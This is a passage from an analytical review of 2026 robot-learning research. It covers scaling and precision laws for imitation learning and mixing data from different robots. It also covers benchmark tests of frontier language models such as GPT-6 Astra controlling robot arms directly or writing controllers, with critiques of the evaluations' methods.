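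These are claims by the company and its investor. The 2024 "law" for new places and objects predates GEN-0, so "for the first time" is doubtful. A more serious problem is that Generalist's formula predicts how closely the model's next movement matches a recorded one. In the water-pouring experiments, this kind of error often failed to track performance on a real robot. An error of a few millimeters does no harm while the gripper crosses empty space, but it can ruin the task at contact. A smooth fall in prediction error is therefore weaker evidence than an equally smooth rise in completed tasks.

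A company also can't safely use another's formula. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* describes power laws in imitation learning like those for language models, but the constants in the imitation learning laws depend heavily on design choices, such as how the model divides its inputs into tokens.

### Pooling data from different robots

Large robot datasets usually combine recordings from many machines, which creates a problem that text datasets do not have. Two arms with different joints need different commands to reach the same cup, and their cameras may see it from different angles. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested when such mixtures help. The researchers pretrained the same VLA on four increasingly broad mixtures, then trained each version on a small number of demonstrations of the test tasks. The tests included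 RoboCasa and LIBERO, which are sets of simulated household and tabletop tasks.

| Robot data used in pretraining | Success on RoboCasa | Success on LIBERO (backbone kept fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 66.9% |
| Selected public datasets from Open X-Embodiment | 54.7% | 77.3% |
| The above, plus real recordings from more robots | 48.8% | 73.8% |
| The above, plus simulated recordings | 49.6% | 72.1% |
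| The above, plus recordings of joint movements | 50.0% | 75.1% |

Models pretrained on any of the mixtures beat the one without robot pretraining, but the smallest mixture did best. The team also tested the models on four tasks with a real arm, running ten trials per task. The operators did not know which model they were running, so they could not favor one by placing the objects more carefully. Every pretrained model again clearly beat the one without robot pretraining. The mixture with simulated recordings did worse on three of the four tasks.

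Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to interference between robots, but dilution may explain part of them. The model processed about 61 million samples at the reported training length, while the full mixture held about 180 million. If every mixture had the same training length, each added dataset displaced some of the useful public data. Longer training might have recovered some of the loss.

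How movements are described in the recordings also affects how well the recordings combine. A command can specify where the gripper should go relative to its own position or relative to the room. Pretraining on the full mixture raised success on RoboCasa from 45.1% to 50.0% with the gripper-based description, but made no difference with one of the room-based descriptions. But on the real arm, the best gripper-based and room-based descriptions performed about equally well, so this advantage may be smaller outside simulation.

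A larger study at the Toyota Research Institute found more benefit from pooling data across robots. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, Lin, Arora and colleagues compared 89 policies over 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones. They added 1,150 hours of data from 12 other robot setups to 523 hours from the robot they wanted to improve. The added data made the robot better at new tasks and at coping with changes in lighting and appearance, but had no statistically significant effect on familiar tasks. The benefit was largest when the model trained first on data from the other robots and then on data from the target robot alone.

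In both studies, data from other robots was better than none. But Wang and colleagues show that adding more of it can hurt, and Lin, Arora and colleagues show that the order of training matters. In the 100-task test, GR00T N1.6 did much better on one type of robot than on the others, which Wu, Lu and colleagues attribute to the large share of data from that type in its pretraining. Total hours are therefore a poor measure of data for a robot scaling law, because an hour from a similar robot can help much more than an hour from a different one.

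### The price of precision

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, asked how many demonstrations a robot needs as a known task becomes less forgiving. They trained more than 100 policies in a physics simulator on three tasks:

- **Peg insertion:** the robot puts a square peg into a square hole with a clearance of 4 to 10 millimeters.
- **Cuboid stacking:** it balances one slender block on another. The tolerance is half the width of the block's base, also 4 to 10 millimeters.
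- **Ball rolling:** it rolls a ball through a distant circular target with a radius of 35 to 200 millimeters.

For each tolerance, they trained policies on sets of different sizes, such as 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 demonstrations, and fitted a success-rate law:

log(1 − SR) = a × log N + b

SR is the success rate, N is the number of demonstrations, and a and b are constants for that task and tolerance. The failure rate, 1 − SR, follows a power law in N, and the slope a determines how much more data it takes to reduce failures. For peg insertion at 10 millimeters, a is −0.72, so halving the failure rate takes about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. At 5 millimeters, a is −0.35 and it takes about 7 times as many, and at 4 millimeters, a is −0.19 and it takes 38 times as many. Stacking improves more slowly, and even at its loosest tolerance, halving the failure rate takes about 14 times as many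 demonstrations.

Xu and colleagues then fixed a target success rate and fitted a precision law for the number of demonstrations needed to reach it:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

P is the tolerance, m and n are constants for the chosen success rate, and c is called the limit precision. As P approaches c, the denominator approaches zero and the required number of demonstrations grows without bound. For peg insertion, the fitted value of c is 2.35 millimeters, so according to the law, no number of such demonstrations could teach the robot to insert a peg with 2 millimeters of clearance.

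The published constants make sense if the logarithms are base 2. With natural logarithms, a policy trained on 2,000 demonstrations would have a failure rate above 100% at a clearance of 5 millimeters. A 90% success rate means a failure rate of 0.1, whose base-2 logarithm is −3.32. At 10 millimeters, the success-rate law becomes −3.32 = −0.72 × log N + 5.08, so log N = 11.67 and the robot needs about 3,300 demonstrations. At 5 millimeters, the constants are −0.35 and 2.83, so log N = 17.58 and the robot needs about 196,000 demonstrations. The table repeats this calculation for each clearance and compares the results with the precision law.

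| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success (success-rate law) | Demonstrations for 90% success (success-rate law) | Demonstrations for 90% success (precision law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 350 | 3,300 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 640 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| 6 mm | 1,400 | 36,000 | 39,000 |
| 5 mm | 2,000 | 196,000 | 305,000 |
| 4 mm | 5,300 | 25 million | 29 million |

Halving the clearance from 10 to 5 millimeters multiplies the data needed by about six for 50% success and by about sixty for 90% success. Added precision thus increases the data requirement by a larger factor when the robot must also be more reliable. If each demonstration took half a minute, 196,000 demonstrations would fill about 1,600 hours, which a large company could afford to collect for one valuable task. The 25 million demonstrations needed for a 4-millimeter clearance would fill more than 200,000 hours, nearly as much as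 the whole GEN-0 dataset.

The larger numbers are rough. The figure of 196,000 is about 100 times the largest set in the example sizes above, so a small error in the slope changes it greatly. Agreement between the two laws is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because Xu and colleagues fitted the precision law to numbers they had calculated from the success-rate law. The increase in difficulty between 10 and 4 millimeters is better supported, since they trained policies at both tolerances.

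### Lowering the limit without more data

The 2.35-millimeter limit belongs to the whole system, including its cameras and its demonstrator. Xu and colleagues changed one part at a time and fitted the law again:

| Change to the peg-insertion system | Limit precision c |
|---|---|
| None | 2.35 mm |
| Remove the camera on the robot's wrist | 3.85 mm |
| Use a demonstrator that inserts the peg directly | 1.27 mm |
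| Vary only the positions of the objects | 1.00 mm |

The wrist camera gives a close view of the peg and the hole. According to the fitted law, a robot without one could not reach a clearance of 3.5 millimeters with any amount of data. A company with such a robot would do better to buy a camera than to record more demonstrations.

The policy learned better from a demonstrator that failed more often. The original demonstrator was a script that knew the exact position of every object. It paused at the hole to make two extra alignments, and at 5 millimeters it succeeded about 98% of the time. Its replacement pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the team kept only the successful attempts for training. With the original demonstrator, similar camera images could precede either another correction or the final push, so the policy had no clear movement to copy. A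 skilled operator's small corrections may therefore make demonstrations less useful for training robots.

The last row of the table shows how precision depends on the breadth of situations a robot must handle. In the original setup, the objects also varied in size and orientation, and the hole could be in different places on the box. Removing this variation more than halved the limit. Factories can do the same by holding every part in a fixed position, but this isn't possible in homes.

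### How far the precision law reaches

All these policies ran in simulation, on one model of arm with a two-fingered gripper. The robot had cameras and joint readings but no touch sensors. Adding touch sensors might lower c further, as the wrist camera did. The tightest clearance tested was 4 millimeters, so the limits of 1 to 3.85 millimeters are extrapolated from the shape of the curve. A different curve could rise just as steeply between 10 and 4 millimeters without reaching a hard limit.

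Xu and colleagues also used a single learning method, and each policy learned one task without the broad robot pretraining that a VLA receives. Pretraining might reduce the number of demonstrations needed or lower the limit. In ball rolling, more data brought no predictable improvement until the team used a larger network, after which the success-rate law fitted almost perfectly. If a company sees no benefit from more data, the cause could therefore be a network that is too small rather than a task that robots cannot learn.

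The policies learned only by imitation. Reinforcement learning might follow a different curve, because a robot that practices sees the results of its own mistakes, many of which never appear in demonstrations. The team did use reinforcement learning to train the ball-rolling demonstrator, because it could not write a good script for that task, and the policies that copied this demonstrator still followed the precision law. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a robot that practices for itself would also follow it. A fair comparison would have to count practice attempts as well as demonstrations, since both take time on a real robot.

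## Tests of language models that control robot arms directly

The policies in those experiments all learned from demonstrations how to move. Some researchers had already tried skipping that step with GPT-4, and from September 2026 several teams reported doing so with a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. They connected Astra and other frontier models to robot arms and had the model choose every movement target. This approach is called direct control or "LLM as policy" (LLM stands for large language model). If a model can handle objects without being adapted to a robot, and newer models do it better than older ones, then progress in digital AI is already carrying over to robots, at least on tasks of this kind.

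### From camera images to a movement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, used a simulated robot with two arms. Each trial repeats the same loop:

1. The model receives the written task, color images from three cameras (one at the head and one on each wrist), the position and angle of both grippers, and the joint angles. It gets no depth measurements, so it has to judge distances from flat images.
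2. The model names a target for one or both grippers. A full target gives a position in meters, three angles and how far the gripper should open. The model also writes a short note with its reason.
3. Ordinary software, with no learned parts, checks the target and works out the joint angles that would put the gripper there. Engineers call this calculation inverse kinematics.
4. The arm moves to the target. If the target is out of reach, the arm stays still and the model gets an error message.
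5. The model receives new images, along with the distance by which the gripper missed its target, and chooses again.

The model has at most 100 turns, and the simulator determines whether the task is complete. The model has no ready-made command for picking something up, so it has to build the action from smaller moves. In one successful trial, Astra took 19 turns to move the gripper over a pair of scissors, close it, raise it a few millimeters to check the hold, and lift the scissors clear of the table. The software fills in the path between the model's targets, whereas a VLA would have sent new commands many times a second.

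### Astra's lead on RoboDojo and where it comes from

RoboDojo is a public benchmark with 42 simulated manipulation tasks in five categories. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each task. Its average success rate was 22.48%, compared with 19.34% for DM0.5, the best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, reached 0.88% with the same software, so the software alone cannot explain Astra's result. Until then, language models had generally done poorly at controlling robots directly. Zhang and colleagues report that in tests Anthropic published in July 2026, frontier models completed at most 5.5% of a different set of simulated tasks.

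| RoboDojo category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best trained policy in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% (Xiaomi-Robotics-1) |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% (G0.5) |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% (G0.5) |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% (DM0.5) |
| Open-ended tasks | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% (MolmoAct2) |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | |

Astra's results vary widely by type of task. On open-ended tasks, many of which depend on understanding a written or pictured instruction, it succeeded in 31% of trials, while no trained policy reached 5%. On precision tasks it succeeded in 4%, compared with 20% for the best trained policy. The overall score weights the five categories equally, and Astra ranks first only because of the open-ended tasks. Without them, DM0.5 would average 23.7% and Astra 20.4%.

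The contrast is larger on individual tasks. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of trials, compared with 4.7% for the best trained policy, and succeeded in 40% of trials at a task that requires solving an equation, which no trained policy completed. But G0.5 built a tower of blocks in 79% of trials and Astra in 2%, and DM0.5 inserted tubes into a rack in 59% of trials while Astra never did. In a Mahjong task, Astra could pick out the tile that matched the opponent's, but it never completed the task, which G0.5 did in 90% of trials. Recordings of failed trials show the arm knocking over a half-built tower as it reached for the next block, and missing an object on a moving conveyor belt.

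Precision is thus a weakness of direct control as well as of trained policies, which needed many extra demonstrations to achieve it in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. It is unclear from the scores how much of this weakness comes from the model itself, because Astra had no depth measurements and a list of gripper targets poorly describes a movement that needs continuous contact.

The comparison with the leaderboard is also unequal. Astra received a description of each task from RoboDojo's wiki, including the stages that earn partial credit. Nobody reran the trained policies with those descriptions, which might matter most on the language tasks where Astra's lead is largest. Each language model ran with only one random seed, and outsiders cannot check whether Astra's training data included material about the benchmark.

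Astra's success rate also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The robot company Galbot tested it on ten tasks from RoboLab, another simulated benchmark. Most of the tasks involve picking up an object with one arm and putting it somewhere. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, compared with 18 for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (Galbot Team, 2026, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*). *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 trials (92%) on RoboMME, a benchmark of tasks that require memory. That is 31 percentage points above the best trained policy on the leaderboard. Astra's memory score on RoboDojo may be lower partly because Zhang and colleagues kept only the images from the last two turns. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes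 the first reports on Astra as a partial account of its abilities, because each focuses on particular benchmarks or settings.

Zhang and colleagues also gave Astra one worked example per trial, recorded with the objects in a different arrangement. Across 340 matched trials, success fell from 22.9% without an example to 17.9% with images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% with a description in words. With examples, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 300 attempts at tasks it had previously failed every time. Perhaps Astra could already work out what to do but lacked the precision to do it, or perhaps it copied positions that were wrong for the new arrangement. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it did not test more than one example per trial.

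### Moving to real arms

When Zhang and colleagues moved from the simulator to real arms, Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, and the team stopped the tests. Nobody was hurt. The team kept 33 trials covering 12 tasks, and one trial, which involved stacking bowls, was a complete success. These trials are a selected sample, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate, but they show that the software's checks were not enough to keep the robot safe.

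In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) got far better results on real arms by giving Astra a wrist camera that measured depth and letting it write and run programs during the task. For example, a program could convert a point in an image into a position on the table. Astra could revise a program whenever new images showed that something had gone wrong. This is a looser form of direct control because code does some of the work, but no trained robot policy is involved. Each trial could last up to two hours. Putting an object in a bowl was so easy that the team chose harder tasks, and Astra succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task configurations.

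| Task | Successes | Mean time | Mean cost of the model | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble eight parts into four pairs | 8 of 10 | 37 min | $16.62 | 5 of 5, 8 min |
| Build a pyramid of blocks | 10 of 10 | 22 min | $11.69 | 5 of 5, 10 min |
| Turn six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 38 min | $21.07 | 5 of 5, 17 min |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 min | $8.24 | 4 of 5, 4 min |
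| Fold a towel in sequence | 5 of 5 | 51 min | $24.14 | not tested |
| Fold both ends of a towel at once | 3 of 5 | 21 min | $7.46 | not tested |

The times and costs cover successful trials only. The samples are small, and a robot that fails a quarter of the time would still have a 24% chance of succeeding five times out of five. In one 49-minute assembly run, planning and reasoning took 68% of the time and the robot's movements took 24%. The faster version let Astra submit several moves at once and reuse its position measurements, stopping if a move went wrong. It cut the mean time by more than half on all five tasks where the team tried it. Much of the delay therefore came from how the software used the model, and engineers can reduce it without waiting for a better model.

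Smaller models can also learn from Astra. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3.6, a freely downloadable model with 35 billion parameters, on 5,658 of Astra's successful runs in simulation. They then tested it on two simulated benchmarks with tasks that were not in the training data. Its success rate rose from 0.8% to 57.5% on the first, where Astra scored 70.6%, and from 8.3% to 62.3% on the second, where Astra scored 82.5%. A frontier model could therefore produce some of the robot data that companies now pay people to record, although Astra's mistakes would limit the value of such data, and these runs came from a simulator.

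### Nine models with 40 actions each

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same pair of real arms. Robocurve, a group that evaluates AI models on robots, ran the study. The six tasks were versions of RoboDojo tasks, such as stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting three objects in a safe. Some models ran at several settings, which gave 15 configurations. Each configuration had 20 trials per task, with at most 40 actions per trial. Unlike in the tests by Jia and colleagues, the models could not write programs to move the arms, and the software limited how far an arm could travel in one action.

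Trials earned partial credit. Each object placed in the safe was worth 25%, and closing the lid brought the score to 100%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best mean score, 48.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.13 points behind. The models typically got about halfway through a task, which is different from finishing half of the tasks. Full completions were relatively rare, but the five stronger models succeeded in at least 70% of trials on the bowl task. The four weaker models succeeded in at most 25% of trials on that task.

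Stronger models grasped objects more efficiently and were better at checking whether they held them. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of attempts, compared with 32% to 39% for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The bowls were too wide to grip except by their thin walls. The gripper gave the same reading whether or not it held a bowl, so the only reliable check was to try lifting it. The stronger models consistently did this, while the weaker ones often wasted actions regrasping a bowl they already held.

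When a stronger model scored poorly, it had usually made a mistake it could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table or squeezing a pen cap so that it shot out of reach. All the models did badly at standing up bottles, which lay so far away that the robot had to extend its arms almost fully to reach them. The models stood up one bottle in six of 180 trials and never stood up two.

### Does performance double every 54 days?

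Leet and colleagues estimate that performance doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026. They took each configuration that set a new record, plotted the logarithm of its mean score against the model's release date, and fitted a straight line. This is equivalent to the formula

S(t) = S₀ × 2^(t / 53.9)

where S is the mean score, S₀ is the score at the start, and t is the time in days. The method follows METR, a research organization that tracks the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete. Task length has no upper limit, but a score cannot exceed 100%. Starting from 48.4%, the formula gives 96.8% after one more doubling and passes 100% after about 56 days, so the trend cannot last much longer on this test.

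A doubling of the score is also a poor measure of reliability. Going from 90% to 99% raises the score by only a tenth, but it cuts the shortfall from a perfect score from 10 percentage points to 1. Employers may care more about that improvement than about a doubling from 45% to 90%.

The four-month period is also short, with time for only about two doublings at this rate. Leet and colleagues resampled the trials and obtained a 95% interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days for the doubling time. Leaving out one record-setting configuration at a time gave estimates from 44.3 to 61.1 days. These ranges reflect chance in the trials and the influence of single models, but not the possibility that six other tasks would give a different rate or that the trend is not exponential.

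The limit of 40 actions rewards models for using few moves. Claude Opus 5 missed 33% of its grasps, about the same share as the stronger models, but it took an average of 6.7 actions to position its gripper for each one and ran out of actions early. When Jia and colleagues gave models ample time, depth measurements and the use of code, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the weaker models in the Robocurve test, each completed a simpler assembly task in all five trials, as did Astra. A more generous limit would probably have raised the older models' scores by a larger factor and lengthened the doubling time, so Leet and colleagues' figure is better evidence of growing efficiency than of models gaining skills they lacked in July. They defend the limit on the grounds that a robot that needs twenty minutes for a short task is of little use.

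The grading is another weakness. Astra, one of the nine models under test, graded every trial, including its own, from camera footage. It might be lenient toward movements it would have chosen itself, or misjudge whether a cap sits properly on a pen. Gemini 4 Argon came first, which is some evidence against strong favoritism, but only a comparison with human graders would show how accurate the scores are. Astra also gave credit for the furthest stage a trial reached, even if the robot later undid its work, so the scores somewhat overstate how the trials ended.

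Even with these caveats, the improvement looks real. The large gap on the bowl task is hard to attribute to the curve or the grader, and newer models from all three companies did better than older ones. The best rate also rose from 12.4 to 54.4 completed stages an hour, and the lowest cost fell from $2.36 to $0.38 per stage. But no model was best at everything. The fastest configuration, a version of Astra, cost $4.51 per stage, while the cheapest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, took over four minutes per stage. Gemini 4 Argon was the slowest, and the robot's arms sometimes overheated because they stayed outstretched between its commands.

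### Seeing and correcting, or knowing how to move

What these results imply for later models depends on why the tested models succeed. They may be good at judging where things are and at noticing and correcting mistakes, or they may have absorbed detailed knowledge of how robots move, as trained policies do. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by running Astra on 20 simulated RoboLab tasks, three times each, and changing one part of the control software at a time.

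When Astra had to specify joint angles instead of gripper positions, it often wrote code to calculate them by inverse kinematics. Without inverse kinematics, its success rate fell from 43.3% to 20.0% when it specified the angles themselves, and from 48.3% to 16.7% when it specified changes in them. Its success rate also fell, from 58.3% to 40.0%, when it had to specify every small step of a movement rather than a target a few steps ahead. Astra's skill therefore seems to rest on something other than the detailed control of movement that trained policies learn.

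Astra succeeded much more often when it had better views of the scene. Its success rate rose from 65.0% to 83.3% when the team increased the image resolution from 224 × 126 to 640 × 360 pixels, and fell from 65.0% to 30.0% when they removed the wrist camera. Wu, Liao and colleagues also asked Astra to estimate where the target objects were, and its average error fell from 14.1 centimeters at the lowest resolution to 9.1 at the highest. They conclude that accurate spatial perception explains most of the model's success.

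"Accurate" overstates the result, since an error of 9 centimeters is enough to miss a cup completely. Success therefore depends heavily on correction. In the team's own recordings, the first grasp often fails and later adjustments succeed. Jia and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They tested a comparison method called ASPIRE, in which Astra writes a program in advance, refines it in simulation and on the real robot, and then cannot change it. The finished programs built the pyramid in 1 of 10 trials and never completed the four-pair assembly. When Astra could watch and revise as it worked, it built the pyramid in all 10 trials and completed the assembly in 8 of 10.

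To test self-correction, Zhang and colleagues interfered with eight pickups that Astra could already do. Astra succeeded in all eight with the camera images upside down, in four with the coordinate axes reversed, and in three when the software shifted every movement by a random distance averaging 10 centimeters. In one trial with reversed axes, Astra's output after a few moves included a note that it had confused forward and back. The numbers are rough because each condition had only eight trials, and the instructions for the reversed axes gave changed limits that might have served as a hint. No trained policy took the same test, so the results cannot show that frontier models correct themselves better than trained policies do.

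The joint-angle experiment doesn't show that Astra knows nothing about movement either. Deciding where to grip a bowl, from which side to approach it and when to test the hold takes some understanding of physical action. Finding the joint angles for a given position is a geometry problem that people never consciously solve when they reach for something. Astra may just be poor at solving it without code. Wu, Liao and colleagues also accept that the drop may come from the control interface or from trouble generating the numbers.

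Their best system succeeded in 83.3% of trials on RoboLab's full set of 120 tasks, against 28.0% for π0.5. That system also used a trained VLA to propose movements for Astra to refine, so its score does not measure direct control alone. On the 20 tasks that guided the system's design, Astra succeeded in 90.0% of trials without the VLA and 96.7% with it. On a real arm, the system succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. It stacked blocks and packed fruit every time, but often failed to turn on a toy faucet with a small switch or put flowers in a vase, which both need fine positioning.

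If general vision and reasoning explain most of this success, further progress in digital AI should keep improving robots on similar tasks. But when Zhang and colleagues say that a model has no robot training, they mean only that nobody trained it on robot tasks for their evaluation. The developers could have included robot recordings or exercises in judging positions in its original training, and outsiders cannot tell whether they did. If they did, some of the progress would come from new training data aimed at physical tasks, not from general progress in digital AI. Also, not every new model improves much. GPT-6 Sol still closed its gripper on nothing in 59% of attempts, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

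### What slow gripper control leaves out

In nearly all these tests, a two-fingered gripper moves, stops and waits for its next target. The targets don't specify force, as with current trained policies, so the results are weak evidence about tasks like tightening a bolt or kneading dough. The throwing task is fast, but Astra could plan the swing and the moment of release in advance. A throw ends long before a model can respond to a new image, so the model can't correct it partway through the way a person adjusts to catch a slipping plate.

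The Galbot Team also tested Astra on simulated hands with many joints. On ten tasks, such as hanging up a mug and putting bread in a slot, Astra scored 16.6 out of 100 when it controlled the hands directly, with partial credit for progress. A version of π0.5 trained on 100 demonstrations of each task scored 44.2. Astra had done better than π0.5 on the simple RoboLab tasks, where Astra used a gripper and π0.5 had no training on the test tasks.

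The gap was even larger when the hand had to turn an object it already held. A policy trained on the task by reinforcement learning kept a cylinder close to the moving target angle 76.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Astra. With a rectangular block, the figures were 63.5% and 4.4%, although Astra never dropped it. Turning an object in the hand requires some fingers to let go and move while others hold on. Astra mostly kept its grip and turned the block too slowly. The trained policies could issue a new command 20 times a second and received different sensor information, so the test compares whole systems rather than knowledge of movement alone.

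Direct control was far too slow for walking in real time. Astra had to specify the motion of a humanoid's whole body, which a trained controller then tried to follow. Astra made five attempts at an obstacle course and never reached the goal, while a learned motion generator finished in 13 seconds. In the last attempt, 30 seconds of motion took 250 calls to the model, averaging 40 seconds each, or about 2.8 hours of computation while the simulator was paused. Sending 20 separate commands a second would require calls about 800 times as fast. Sending several commands per call would reduce that factor, but the robot would then respond less often to new sensor readings.

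Astra was more useful on the multi-jointed hands when it supervised a trained policy. The Galbot Team let π0.5 propose each movement and had Astra accept or correct it. The combination scored 61.6, better than either alone, although Astra corrected only 12% of the steps. Most corrections dealt with missed grasps, dropped objects and failed placements. On ten difficult RoboDojo tasks, the success rate was 26% when Astra controlled the robot directly and 48% when it supervised. On the simple RoboLab tasks, however, the combination did slightly worse than Astra alone. In a test with a mobile robot, both direct control and the combination failed every attempt at a coffee-mug task that π0.5 completed three times out of five.

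## Tests of language models used to build or program robot controllers

A frontier model can also help a robot without choosing its movements. It can serve as the backbone of a trained policy, write the program that moves the robot's arm, or train a policy that then runs on its own. A frontier model has indirect control of a robot when it writes code for, trains or directs another controller. A small program or network built this way can send commands hundreds of times a second, which no frontier model can yet do.

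### The leapfrog argument

Michael's essay *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation in August 2026, is the best-known argument that language models can help build or program robot controllers. It starts from the point, described in the first section, that new frontier models have barely affected robots because small backbones already do their job well enough.

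Michael thinks this could change abruptly once frontier models pass some capability threshold. A model that could work out how objects slide and bend might build simulators so realistic that policies trained in them need no real data. It might also infer the movement commands missing from existing videos, or invent a better training method. A robotics lab could use a newly released model to train a far better policy almost at once. Scaling laws based on today's data collection would underestimate such progress, because they hold only if labs keep working in the same way.

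The essay presents this as a possibility and gives reasons for doubt. Capable robots may need data that people can only collect slowly in the real world. Coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct programs) had not yet greatly accelerated robotics despite their success in nearby fields, which Michael takes as possible evidence that such data is essential. The essay's closest example of learning from video alone is a navigation skill that Figure trained without robot demonstrations. But Figure apparently recorded the video for this purpose, and trained the robot's movement controllers on teleoperation and simulation.

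Michael also listed direct control as a possible route. The first tests of Astra, published about a month later, showed that a new frontier model could make a large difference to slow work with a gripper. These tests provide little evidence about the other routes.

### Replacing the small backbone

If small backbones are already good enough, a much larger one should make little difference. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six backbones, from one with 2 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 552 billion. The team left each backbone unchanged and trained only an action head, a smaller network that turns the backbone's internal representation of the images and instruction into a sequence of movements. Every action head had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations.

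The table shows success rates on two parts of the simulated LIBERO benchmark, Goal and Long. The Goal tasks depend on understanding the instruction, and the Long tasks require several steps.

| Demonstrations per task | Goal, 2B | Goal, 32B | Goal, 552B | Long, 2B | Long, 32B | Long, 552B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 61.2% | 77.4% | 24.0% | 37.6% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 56.0% | 66.4% | 75.0% |
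| 25 | 85.2% | 90.4% | 97.6% | 69.6% | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 82.4% | 83.8% | 86.8% |

On Goal, the largest backbone did slightly better with 10 demonstrations than the smallest did with 50. Its advantage shrinks as data grows, and with 50 demonstrations the 32-billion-parameter backbone did almost as well as the largest. So a better backbone can replace some robot data, mainly where there is little of it.

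The largest backbone also made policies more robust. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects or surroundings after training, the policy with the largest backbone succeeded in 45.1% of trials, compared with 31.3% for the best smaller backbone. But the same policy had succeeded in over 96% of trials on the unchanged tasks, so the changes still cut its success rate by more than half. Gains were smaller on five simulated tasks that need two many-jointed hands. With the objects randomized, average success was 42.1% with the largest backbone and 38.1% with the best smaller ones.

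The largest backbone's advantage may not come from its size. On RoboCasa, with 100 demonstrations per task, every backbone from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters scored between 43% and 46%, while the largest, DeepSeek's model, scored 54.9%. DeepSeek's model also differs from the others in design and training, and it received 568 tokens per observation instead of 212, which may have given it a more detailed view. The experiment shows that this backbone helps, but not which of these differences is responsible.

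Yu and colleagues also had a real two-armed robot pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. The policy with the largest backbone, which has hundreds of billions of parameters, succeeded in 9 of 10 trials from familiar positions, and the policy with a 2-billion-parameter backbone succeeded in 4. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. A third policy used the small backbone of π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had already trained on large amounts of robot data, and succeeded in 8 trials. Robot data therefore helped nearly as much on this task as the largest backbone did. When the team moved the charger or the power strip to unfamiliar positions, the policy with the largest backbone succeeded in 8 of 15 trials, the 2-billion-parameter one in 5 and the π0.5 one in 7.

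All the failures from familiar positions happened while the robot was inserting the plug. In successful trials, insertion took a median of 58 seconds with the largest backbone and 86 seconds with the smallest. A better backbone may therefore help with fine positioning as well as understanding instructions, which is more than Michael's account of backbones allows for.

The large backbone was fast enough for this work because it writes no text and uses only some of its parameters for each token. In RoboCasa it took 216 milliseconds to produce a sequence of movements, compared with 115 for the smallest backbone. The large one needed four Nvidia H200 chips instead of one, a considerable expense for a single robot. The method also needs access to the network's internal representations, which a robotics company can get from a model with downloadable weights but not from one it can only use through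 the developer's servers.

### Programs written by the model

A language model that moves a robot arm badly may still be able to write a good program for it. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, compared several ways of connecting 12 models to robots. The tests covered a simulated arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid, and simple control problems such as balancing a pendulum. A model could command the motors or gripper directly, write a controller in Python, train a policy by reinforcement learning, or give instructions to a policy that someone else had trained.

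Direct control of the arm mostly failed. The models, which predate Astra, each made 200 attempts at LIBERO tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, and succeeded in 0% to 5.5% of them, or at most 11 attempts. They often reached or touched the right object before failing. Success on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview when the team added a cursor that the model could place on the image to learn which object was there and how far away it was.

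Writing code helped most with legged robots. Controlling the four-legged robot's motors in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced only one every few seconds, so the team paused the simulator while the models worked. A Python controller doesn't have this problem because it runs without the model. Three of Anthropic's models wrote controllers that kept the robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which the team considered long enough to show stable balance. But no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, and one of the best models, Opus 4.6, never righted the four-legged robot when it started on its back.

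In the simple control problems, nearly all the models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a controller by hand. To train a policy, a model has to choose the reward, the network and the training schedule, and a poor choice may become apparent only after a long training run. The exception was a new pinball-like game, where only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent policy.

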